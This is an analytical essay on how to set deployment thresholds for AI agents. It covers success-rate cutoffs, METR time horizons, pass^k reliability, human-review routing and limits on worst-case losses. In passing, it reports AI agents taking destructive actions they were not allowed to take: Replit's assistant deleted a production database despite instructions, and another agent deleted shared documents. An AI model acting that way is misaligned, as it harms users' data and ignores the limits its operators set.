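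Weighting by value requires the prices that the threshold was supposed to avoid, but some markets already set them. OpenAI built its SWE-Lancer benchmark from more than 1,400 freelance software tasks on Upwork, with total payouts of over $1 million and individual payouts of up to $32,000. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the engineering tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones, in which the model chooses between technical proposals. Its estimated earnings were $403,000, or about 40% of the money. That share lies between the two pass rates, so these figures don't show whether the model did better on low-paid or high-paid tasks. Still, a benchmark with priced tasks can report both the pass rate and the share of money earned with little extra work.

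Where nobody knows the prices, a contract can set a separate minimum success rate for each class of task. In the example above, the first agent would qualify for the small tasks and the second for the large ones, and together they would earn the full $5,950. But a random sample of 100 tasks would contain only about five large ones, which is very few for judging an agent.

The mix of tasks also affects the overall rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's internal agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code to serve models. An equal mix of monitoring and serving-code tasks would give a success rate of 52%. If nine in ten were monitoring tasks and the rest were serving-code tasks, the same agents would score about 74%. A vendor could therefore reach a higher threshold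 by changing the test, so the contract has to specify where the tasks come from as well as the percentage.

Tests can also favor easy work by accident, because tasks that a computer can grade are easier to include. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A success rate from automatically graded coding tasks would not reveal this weakness.

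### How the chosen percentage changes the verdict

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks an agent can do at a given success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that time and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the agent spends on them, which is usually several times shorter.

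In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives the model's 50% horizon as 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above that length. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours. A deployer with 8-hour tasks of this kind would therefore release the model under a minimum success rate of 50% but not under one of 80%.

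The required success rate can also change which model looks best. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, the model set a record at the 50% level, with a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. At the 80% level, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as those of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A firm that needed an 80% success rate therefore had much less reason to upgrade than one that accepted 50%.

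Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be sensitive to broken tasks. If a design mistake makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent can score only 99%.

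METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in a similar way, because the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate in the 2025 paper, every 207 and 204 days respectively. This is a reasonable argument about growth, but someone deciding on a release needs to know how long the 99% horizon is today, and the growth rate is little help in estimating that.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of percentage. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, using data the companies published on their own research work. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The figures are not directly comparable with METR's because the agents and tasks differ, but they are a reason not to treat 80% success on a benchmark as evidence of 80% success on the job.

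### What a constant failure rate would imply

Without measurements of the 99% horizon, a deployer might try to calculate it from the 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to do this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps. If the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, *h*, and the success rate on a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

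Solving for *t* gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability *p*: *t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*). For 80%, this is 0.32*h*, about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, it is 0.0145*h*, about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

The model also predicts how long deployers would have to wait for a more reliable agent. A factor of 69 is about 6.1 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed, agents would reach a 99% success rate on a task about three and a half years after reaching 50%. At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, the wait would be about two years.

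Ord has since changed his mind, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on rather than staying constant. The evidence comes from fitting a more flexible curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*), where *s* sets the time scale and *κ* the shape. The failure rate is constant when *κ* is 1 and falls over time when *κ* is below 1. The best models had *κ* values between 0.6 and 0.9. This fits METR's finding that 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to a *κ* between about 0.63 and 0.82.

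A failure rate that declines during a task helps on long tasks, but it is worse for anyone who needs very high reliability, because more of the failures come early. The following table applies each shape to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Shape of the curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (*κ* = 1) | 5 h 9 min | 14 min |
| Slightly declining (*κ* = 0.9) | 4 h 32 min | 9 min |
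| Strongly declining (*κ* = 0.6) | 2 h 25 min | 50 seconds |

All three curves agree at 50%, but their 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two and their 99% horizons by a factor of about 17. A small error in the assumed shape of the curve makes a large difference that far from the data, so a deployer who needs a 99% success rate has to test for 99%.

*Within-task hazards* also disputes what the declining curve means. The agent may become less likely to fail as it works, but the same curve could appear if the failure rate were constant within each task and differed between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half. It succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, it would then succeed on only 6% of eight-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 25%, and nearly all of those successes come from the easier half.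 The averages alone would suggest that the failure rate fell over time, even though it was constant within each task.

The two explanations call for different responses. If the tasks differ, a deployer may be able to reach a high threshold now by giving the agent only the tasks that suit it. To find out which explanation is right, a deployer can run the same task repeatedly, because a single curve across tasks is consistent with both.

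### Succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report a success rate averaged over many tasks, which doesn't show how the failures are spread. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k to show this. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. It differs from pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds.

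Agent E has a 90% chance of success on each task. Agent F always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

| Agent | Success rate | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90% | 0.9⁸ = 43% | almost 100% |
| F | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both agents fail equally often, and if all tasks have the same stakes, they have the same expected value. But F would meet a contract requirement of at least 80% on pass^8, and E would not. If *p* is an agent's success rate on a particular task, pass^k is the average of *p*^*k* over all tasks. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same *p*. So when two agents have the same success rate, the one with the higher pass^k has its failures concentrated on fewer tasks.

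Concentrated failures are easier to manage if the operator can recognize the difficult tasks. F's operator could give the tenth task to a person and rely on F completely for the rest. E's operator can't do this, because any task may fail, but retries help E much more. If someone can easily check each answer, allowing two attempts raises E's success rate to 99% and leaves F's at 90%. A high pass^k is therefore most useful when the agent works unattended and users expect the same request to get the same result each time.

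Real agents fall between E and F. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that on the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts for 25% of tasks, and calls this a striking reliability gap. But if GPT-4o had been like E, with a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of tasks, so a good part of its work was already dependable in 2024.

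To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run it *n* times and count the successes, *c*. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With nine successes in ten runs, for example, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applied the measure to newer models, running each of 507 business tasks 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%, behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of only 17.6%. A deployer who can check every answer might choose Kimi K3, but one who wants to let the agent work unsupervised would do better with Opus 5 or Astra.

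The reported pass^k also depends on how it is estimated. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 runs for 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, but its reported pass^20 is 11.75%. The benchmark uses a "plug-in" estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes therefore contributes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, but would contribute zero under the estimator from τ-bench. A contract that specifies pass^k should also specify the formula.

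Repeated runs are also useful after an update, because the new version can have the same success rate as the old one but fail at tasks that users had come to rely on. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) classifies each task by whether the agent solves it on every run, then uses a paired statistical test to compare the tasks gained in an update with those lost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for example, still uses τ-bench for this kind of work.

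### READY: a success target for the agent and its reviewers

An agent that misses a threshold on its own may still meet it with some human help. Chatrath and colleagues built their READY framework, published in September 2026, around this possibility. Their employer, Scale AI, sells evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that agents need this kind of qualification.

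In the simplest version, the agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. The system accepts the answer if the confidence is above a cutoff and otherwise sends the case to a human reviewer. The success rate of the whole system is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*_h,

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the success rate among those cases and *a*_h is the success rate among the reviewed ones. The expected cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − *c*) times the cost of a review. READY looks for the cutoff with the lowest cost at which *R* still meets the target. If every review costs the same, this is the cutoff that sends the fewest cases to people.

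Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the relevant measurements, apply the clinical standard and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It succeeds if its answer matches the reference. They used 375 cases to choose the cutoffs and the other 375 for the final test. The target success rate was 76%. They chose cutoffs that reached 81% on the first set, and a system qualified only if a cautious lower estimate of its success rate on the second set was at least 76%.

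The main comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Working alone on the first 375 cases, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5% correctly. To meet a minimum success rate of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to human reviewers, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. At a hypothetical price of $50 per review, using Sonnet 5 would save $4,800 per thousand cases.

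This is because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 gave the correct one higher confidence about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so about 60% of the time (counting ties as half). Confidence unrelated to correctness would give 50%. The difference affects *R* through the accuracy of the answers that the system accepted without review, which was about 84% for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4. Even a mediocre signal reduced the amount of review needed. If the system had picked cases for review at random, it would have had to send nearly half of them to people to reach 81% with either model.

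All these figures depend on *a*_h, the share of cases sent to reviewers that they resolve. Chatrath and colleagues assumed a value of 90% without measuring it, and they acknowledge that the cases sent to review may be harder than average. They repeat the analysis with other values in an appendix.

| Assumed success of reviewers | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
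| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 27.2 |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 20.3 |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 9.6 |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 1.6 |

The difference between the two models almost disappears with perfect reviewers, and is nearly three times as large as in the main result with reviewers who succeed 80% of the time. The models' ranking never changes, but a company would need to measure how often its own reviewers succeed before using the size of the difference to decide how much more to pay for Sonnet 5.

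The assumption also limits the success rate a hospital can achieve. Fewer than 90% of each system's accepted answers were correct, so no combination of agent and reviewers could reach 90%. A hospital that wanted 95% would have to improve its reviewers first, whichever model it chose.

Other results show that a success target can give odd verdicts. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy when working alone, at 75.7%, but was the only one of the 16 systems that failed to qualify. Its cutoff sent just 10.9% of cases to review and produced an estimated success rate of 76.2%, too close to the target to allow for sampling error. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person, so a hospital that released it would pay for the agent and still have people check everything. The model used just five confidence levels, and no cutoff between them met the requirement.

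The verdicts also depend on what counts as success. About 22% of all runs contained a serious procedural defect, including some that reached a correct answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, accuracy fell by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points, depending on the system. Across the targets they tried, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53% to about 70%. In their appendix, they describe GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 as "undeployable" under this stricter definition, but the results there show that both models qualify, with 46.9% and 41.6% of cases sent to review.

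The researchers compared their method with a cruder rule that sends every "indeterminate" answer to a person regardless of confidence. They predicted that this rule would waste reviewers' time, but on average it needed slightly less review than their method, 48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%, because indeterminate answers were wrong much more often than definite ones. They suggested that a deployer could use both signals, the confidence level and whether the answer is indeterminate.

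READY finds the cheapest way to reach a target but takes the target itself as given. By the formula above, 76% is the break-even rate when a wrong audit loses about 3.2 times what a correct one gains, and the case study gives no reason to think this ratio is right for kidney injuries. It also compares the agents with the target rather than the hospital's current process, so a system could qualify and still be worse than the clinicians it replaces. The framework allows an extra limit on severe losses, but the case study doesn't use one. It therefore counts a missed kidney injury and a false alarm as equal failures, although the first could kill a patient and the second might take a few minutes of a doctor's time.

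## The case for bounding the worst losses

Under expected value, a missed kidney injury counts as worse than a false alarm, but enough correct audits can still outweigh a death. Many people think gains elsewhere shouldn't offset such losses. They want an agent to stay within a limit on its worst losses before anyone considers its average result. Such a limit is optional in READY but is the main test under the bounded-downside rule.

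### Losses that later gains cannot repair

One argument for a limit is that a firm has to stay in business to collect its average gains. Suppose D has a one-in-two-million chance per task of losing $10 million, which is rare enough that D still passes the expected-value rule. A firm that starts with $5 million and keeps all its profits needs about 645,000 tasks to build reserves of $10 million. The loss has a 28% chance of happening before then and bankrupting the firm.

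Bankruptcy also costs the firm its future profits, so a correct expected-value calculation would add these to the $10 million. To do that, the firm would have to forecast its profits for years ahead. It already knows its reserves, and refusing to risk more than it has gives much the same protection.

Other losses leave the firm solvent but can't be undone. Later correct audits don't bring back a patient who has died, and a company that publishes its customers' medical records can't make them private again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, gives a more ordinary example of two file-management agents that few people would regard as interchangeable, though both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder. The other has twice permanently deleted shared documents and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers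 hours to rebuild.

A limit can also be easier to verify than an average. If a payment system blocks refunds above $500, an agent whose only possible action is issuing one refund per task can't lose more than $500 on a task. The company knows this without estimating any probabilities. The block has to be in the payment system, though, because an agent may ignore its instructions. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

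### Four kinds of limit

The mildest kind of limit caps the probability of a named event, such as a missed kidney injury, so that P(event) ≤ *ε*. Mathematicians call this a chance constraint. A hospital can set the cap without putting a number on how bad an injury is. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they allow higher probabilities for less severe failures. AI developers and their regulators have begun to set limits on severe harm too.

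The economist A. D. Roy proposed an early version of the bounded-downside rule for investors in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952). An investor names a disastrous outcome, *d*, and chooses the assets that make an outcome of *d* or worse least likely. Roy assumed that the investor knew only the mean, *m*, and the standard deviation, *σ*, of each option's outcome, *X*. He therefore used Chebyshev's inequality, by which P(*X* ≤ *d*) is at most *σ*²/(*m* − *d*)² when *d* is below *m*. He chose the option with the highest (*m* − *d*)/*σ* because it minimizes this bound.

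This shortcut works badly for agents with lopsided outcomes. Suppose a disaster is a loss of $500 or more. A can never lose more than $100, and B has a 2% chance of losing $2,000, yet the inequality makes A look riskier, capping the probability of disaster at 48% for A and 35% for B. A's standard deviation is high because its gains are large, and the formula treats large gains the same way as large losses. A deployer who has test results can count the disasters directly instead.

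A limit on value at risk is a chance constraint on losing more than a set amount of money. If the 5% value at risk must be no more than $50, the agent may lose more than $50 on at most 5% of tasks. The average loss on the worst 5% of tasks is never lower than the 5% value at risk, so a $50 limit on that average is at least as hard to meet. The strictest rule limits the largest possible loss, however unlikely it is.

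| Agent | Chance of losing more than $50 | 5% value at risk | Worst-5% average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| B | 2% | none | $788 | $2,000 |
| C | 0% | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| D | 0% | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| D with a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $10 million | 0.00001% | $5 | $25 | $10 million |

With a limit of $50, A fails every measure, and C and the original D pass them all. B passes value at risk but fails the worst-5% average. The last agent fails only on its largest possible loss.

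### Why value at risk can mislead

Value at risk misses B's rare losses, and it can also be zero for each of two agents yet positive for the pair. Suppose two independent agents each have a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a 5% value at risk of zero, because it loses money less than 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them loses $100 is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the 5% value at risk of the pair is $100.

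The worst-5% average doesn't have this problem. For one agent, it is (0.04 × $100) ÷ 0.05, or $80. For the pair, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 0.16% in which both agents fail and 4.84% in which only one does. The average is (0.0016 × $200 + 0.0484 × $100) ÷ 0.05, or $103.20, which is less than the $160 sum of the two agents' separate averages.

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet:

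- An option that never does worse than another has no more risk.
- Adding a certain $10 to every outcome lowers the risk by $10.
- Doubling every outcome doubles the risk.
- Two positions together have no more risk than the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk can violate the last condition, as the two agents show. The worst-5% average meets all four, as Acerbi and Tasche proved.

The last condition matters to a company that approves agents one at a time. Ten independent agents like these would each pass a value-at-risk limit of zero, but there is a 34% chance that at least one loses $100, and their combined value at risk is $200. If all ten always failed together, the company would have a 4% chance of losing $1,000, yet its 5% value at risk would be zero. The worst-5% averages of the ten agents add up to $800, and the combined average can't exceed this whether or not the failures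 coincide. A company can therefore cap its total exposure by giving each agent a share of the limit.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, made the tail average much easier to calculate and control. If *Z* is the loss, the worst-5% average is the lowest value of

*ν* + E[max(*Z* − *ν*, 0)]/0.05

over all choices of *ν*. One way to read the formula is to think of *ν* as a reserve. The deployer pays for the reserve and then pays 20 times the expected loss beyond it. For B, a reserve of $100 gives $860 and a reserve of zero gives $800. The minimum is $788, at a reserve of −$20, which corresponds to B's usual gain. The best reserve is also the value at risk.

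The formula is useful because a developer doesn't have to work out in advance which outcomes belong in the tail, and can search for the best *ν* and the best settings for the agent at the same time. In many applications the combined problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without stopping at a merely good one.

### Measuring severity in agent tests

The Princeton researchers wanted to test agents by the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries that plan for severe failures. They chose 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 τ-bench airline tasks because they contained errors.

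The study divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated runs produce the same outcome. Robustness is whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeds. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how severe the consequences are.

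Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many succeeded less often when the researchers reworded the instructions.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, so this result doesn't measure the worst losses. The researchers excluded safety because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint. The newest models did noticeably better on safety than older ones and broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

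However, the study's safety score is also an average. A language model reads the record of each run and grades any violations by severity, with each grade carrying a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average weight of the violations. An agent that commits a violation of the lowest grade on 8% of tasks scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25, or 0.98. An agent that commits a violation of the highest grade on 2% of tasks also scores 0.98. If the first agent makes small billing errors and the second deletes databases, the score doesn't show the difference that the researchers wanted to expose.

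The grading also caps the weight of a failure at 1, so deleting one customer's records could count as much as deleting every customer's. Either would count only four times as much as a minor slip, whereas B's rare loss is 400 times as large as D's. The grading is lenient in the middle of the scale too. Under the grading model's instructions, exposure of personal data scores 6 to 8 out of 10, and most scores in that range have a weight of 0.5.

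The separate harm severity score can improve when an agent behaves worse, because it averages only over tasks with a violation. An agent that commits one violation, of the highest grade, scores 0 out of 1. If it also commits minor violations on three other tasks, the average severity weight falls from 1 to 0.44 and the score rises to 0.56.

A deployer who wants to limit the worst losses would learn more from a count of the most severe violations, with an estimate of the damage each one did. Even with that information, the deployer could learn little about rare disasters from only 130 runs per model on τ-bench.

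### Accurate systems with large tail losses

Changing a system's settings can also change its worst losses, even when the underlying model stays the same. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) studied this for software that reads mammograms. The software scores each image and flags the patient for follow-up if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms.

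They modeled two services. One screens 50,000 women a year who have no symptoms, of whom 0.8% have cancer. The other examines 6,000 women a year with symptoms or abnormal findings, of whom 15% have cancer. A false alarm costs about $1,200 in screening and $2,500 in diagnosis. A missed cancer has a 2% chance of leading to a paid malpractice claim, which typically costs $250,000 in screening and $500,000 in diagnosis but can cost much more. They generated 1,000 cost scenarios and compared three ways of choosing the threshold.

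| Service | Threshold chosen for | Patients flagged | Cancers found | Worst-5% average loss, compared with the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Highest accuracy | 0.01% | about 1% | +77% |
| Screening | Lowest expected loss | 0.8% | 16% | +51% |
| Screening | Lowest worst-5% average | 15.9% | 67% | lowest |
| Diagnosis | Highest accuracy | 11.9% | 61% | +297% |
| Diagnosis | Lowest expected loss | 36.8% | 86% | +74% |
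| Diagnosis | Lowest worst-5% average | 71.0% | 98% | lowest |

The most accurate threshold for screening is almost useless, because 99.2% of the women are healthy and software that flags nobody is therefore 99.2% accurate. This is an extreme case of the problem with counting all failures equally. In diagnosis, the tail loss at the most accurate threshold is almost four times the lowest possible.

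In screening, reducing the worst losses raises the expected loss. The threshold that minimizes the worst-5% average gives an expected loss of $10.9 million a year and a worst-5% average of $22.0 million. The paper's other figures imply that the lowest expected loss is about $4.6 million, at a threshold where the worst-5% average is about $33 million. Choosing the first threshold over the second cuts the worst-5% average by a third but more than doubles the expected loss, mainly because the software raises about 7,700 false alarms a year.

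These losses include only what the provider and the clinic pay. In the model, 98% of missed cancers lead to no paid claim, so a missed cancer costs only about ten times as much as a false alarm on average. In the worst screening scenarios, it costs 82 times as much. An expected-loss calculation that included the patient's health would also flag far more women. The tail rule therefore finds more cancers partly because it focuses on the worst scenarios, where the cost assigned to a missed cancer is more realistic.

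Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also show that focusing on a smaller tail of bad scenarios doesn't always make a system more cautious. A hospital might face supply shortages, when false alarms waste scarce supplies, and epidemics, when missed cases spread infection. As the hospital narrows its focus from the worst 5% of scenarios to the worst 1%, the best threshold for flagging a case could first rise to conserve supplies and then fall sharply to catch infections. The choice of 5% can therefore affect the decision as much as the dollar limit does.

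### Rejecting an agent whatever its average

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes a system that applies limits on tail risk before it considers expected utility. The system simulates each candidate policy (a rule for choosing actions) in many possible futures. A policy is admissible only if its probability of breaking a constraint and the average of its worst outcomes stay within limits that an institution sets. The system then chooses the admissible policy with the highest expected utility. If no policy qualifies, it refers the decision to a person or takes no action.

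In Duffey's worked example, conditions start normal, but at each of 20 steps there is a 2% chance that they turn bad permanently. In normal conditions, an aggressive policy gains 1.2 per step and a conservative one gains 1. Both lose 2 per step in bad conditions, and the aggressive policy loses an additional 10 when conditions turn bad. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

| Policy | Expected utility | Chance of breaking the constraint | Worst-5% average loss |
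|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8.75 | 7.8% | 47.4 |
| Conservative | 8.87 | 2.0% | 37.6 |

The system rejects the aggressive policy, but the expected-value rule would reject it too, because its expected utility is slightly lower. Duffey describes another setting in which the limits reverse the choice but gives no figures for it.

Expected value and bounded downside conflict if the aggressive policy's one-time loss is 9 instead of 10. Its expected utility then rises to about 9.13, above the conservative policy's 8.86, but its chance of breaking the constraint is still 5.9% and its average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is 46.4. A deployer with a 5% cap on violations would choose the conservative policy, giving up 0.27 in expected utility to avoid these outcomes.

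Duffey accepts that institutions choose the limits and that a small change in them can greatly affect which policies qualify. In the original example, both policies would qualify if the institution tolerated an 8% chance of violation and a tail loss of 48, and neither would if it tolerated only a 1% chance of violation.

### What a hard limit ignores

Critics object that a hard limit ignores differences between losses below it and lets no gain make up for a loss above it. Almost nobody thinks that going one dollar over the limit outweighs everything an agent could earn. With a $50 limit on the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, C still passes if its loss rises from $40 to $50. If its loss is $51, it fails, and it would still fail if its gain rose from $60 to $600, which would give it an expected value of about $307 per task.

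A hard limit makes more sense when the harm has a threshold. A firm with $5 million in reserves survives a loss of $4.9 million but not one of $5.1 million. Bridges with a maximum load and drugs with a lethal dose have similar thresholds. When losses get worse only gradually as they grow, a deployer who uses a limit treats losses just below and just above it very differently, even though they are almost equally bad.

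The strict worst-case rule would forbid nearly every agent that can send messages, edit files or spend money, because almost any of them could conceivably cause an enormous loss. It also treats a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster the same as a one-in-ten chance. The rule is workable when something outside the agent caps the damage, such as a spending limit, a backup or read-only access. Without such a cap, a deployer has to decide which disasters are too unlikely to count, and the rule then becomes a chance constraint.

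Another objection is that leaving things as they are can also be dangerous. Suppose clinicians miss a serious injury in 2% of cases, an agent would miss one in 1% of cases, and they would never miss the same injury. Each missed injury costs $1 million, so the agent halves the expected damage from $20,000 to $10,000 per case. But in 1% of cases it misses an injury that clinicians would have caught, which is a $1 million loss relative to them. Its average net value in the worst 5% of cases is therefore −$200,000, which would fail any ordinary limit.

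Net value compares the agent with the clinicians case by case, so the worst 5% contains the patients whom the agent fails and the clinicians would have helped, while the patients it rescues are at the other end of the distribution. If the hospital looks at total losses instead, the worst 5% of cases average $400,000 with the clinicians and $200,000 with the agent. When disasters also happen under the present process, a deployer should therefore compare total losses with and without the agent. This comparison doesn't settle whether the hospital may harm some patients to save others, which depends on who bears the losses.

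### The implied price of a limit

Defenders of limits reply that the deployer can set a limit, calculate the gain given up by tightening it, and then decide whether the limit is worth keeping. Economists call this lost gain the limit's shadow price. For the four agents, the calculation begins with the best agent that each limit allows.

| Limit on the worst-5% average loss | Best agent allowed | Expected value | Gain given up per dollar of tail loss avoided |
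|---|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | A | +$230 | – |
| $40 to just under $100 | C | +$15 | $215 ÷ $60 = $3.58 |
| $5 to just under $40 | D | +$7.75 | $7.25 ÷ $35 = $0.21 |
| Under $5 | none | $0 | $7.75 ÷ $5 = $1.55 |

Anyone who proposes a $50 limit has to explain why each dollar it takes off the tail average is worth $3.58 of average profit. Tightening the limit from $50 to $30 costs only 21 cents of average profit for each additional dollar taken off. A deployer who thinks the $50 limit is worthwhile should therefore probably tighten it. If 21 cents seems too much, the deployer should question having a limit at all.

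The same calculation works for the other examples. In the altered version of Duffey's simulation, switching to the conservative policy raises the expected loss by 0.27 and reduces the tail loss by 8.8, or about 0.03 of expected loss per unit of tail loss avoided. In mammography screening, the safest threshold raises the expected loss by about 0.56 per unit of tail loss avoided.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that a firm must hold capital of four times its tail loss and that this capital costs 8% a year, so each dollar of tail loss costs the firm 32 cents. At that price, a screening firm that already minimizes its expected loss shouldn't pay 56 cents to avoid a dollar of tail loss. They find that the firm would lose overall from an insurance contract that required the safest threshold, even after counting the other benefits of insurance. They therefore recommend that insurers let such firms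 choose a less strict threshold.

Instead of limiting the worst losses, a deployer could put a price on them and subtract it from expected value, but the two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose the deployer scores each agent by its expected value minus *λ* times its worst-5% average loss. A has the highest score whenever *λ* is below $2.30, and above that every agent scores less than the baseline. No value of *λ* selects C or D, although a $50 limit selects C and a $30 limit selects D. When there are only a few agents to choose from, a limit can select a compromise that no single price would.

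A rise in an agent's profit also affects limits and prices differently. If A's gain doubled to $2,000, keeping the $50 limit would cost $8.58 per dollar of tail loss avoided, up from $3.58. A deployer who relaxed the limit for that reason would be treating it as a price, while one who believes profit can't justify the loss would keep the limit and accept the higher cost.

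## The case for the median outcome

A limit on the worst losses gives little idea of the usual result. The median outcome is a natural guide for an operator who will run an agent only once, because the operator has an even chance of doing at least that well.

### One run, one outcome

Suppose a company will use an agent once, to move its customer records to new software. An agent like A has an expected value of $230, but no single run earns that amount, and seven runs in ten lose $100. The median of −$100 better describes what will probably happen, and a manager responsible for this one project may care more about that than about an average over runs that will never take place.

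A single extreme run also has little effect on the median. If 99 of 100 test runs gain $20 and the other appears to lose $2 million, the average is about −$19,980 and the median is +$20. If that loss comes from a broken grading script, the median is the better summary. In *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, Rostek (2010) adds that fat-tailed outcomes are common in practice, and that quantiles exist even for distributions so fat-tailed that they have no mean.

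The median also requires only a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a customer-service agent pays a wrong refund in 5% of cases, leaves the problem unsolved in 15%, passes it to a person in 25% and solves it in 55%. If people agree that this order runs from worst to best, the median outcome is a solved problem. To compare the agent with the present process, they only have to agree where that process's result falls in the order. An expected-value calculation would need a number for each outcome, and Rostek points out that with categories like these the choice may depend on the numbers someone happened to assign.

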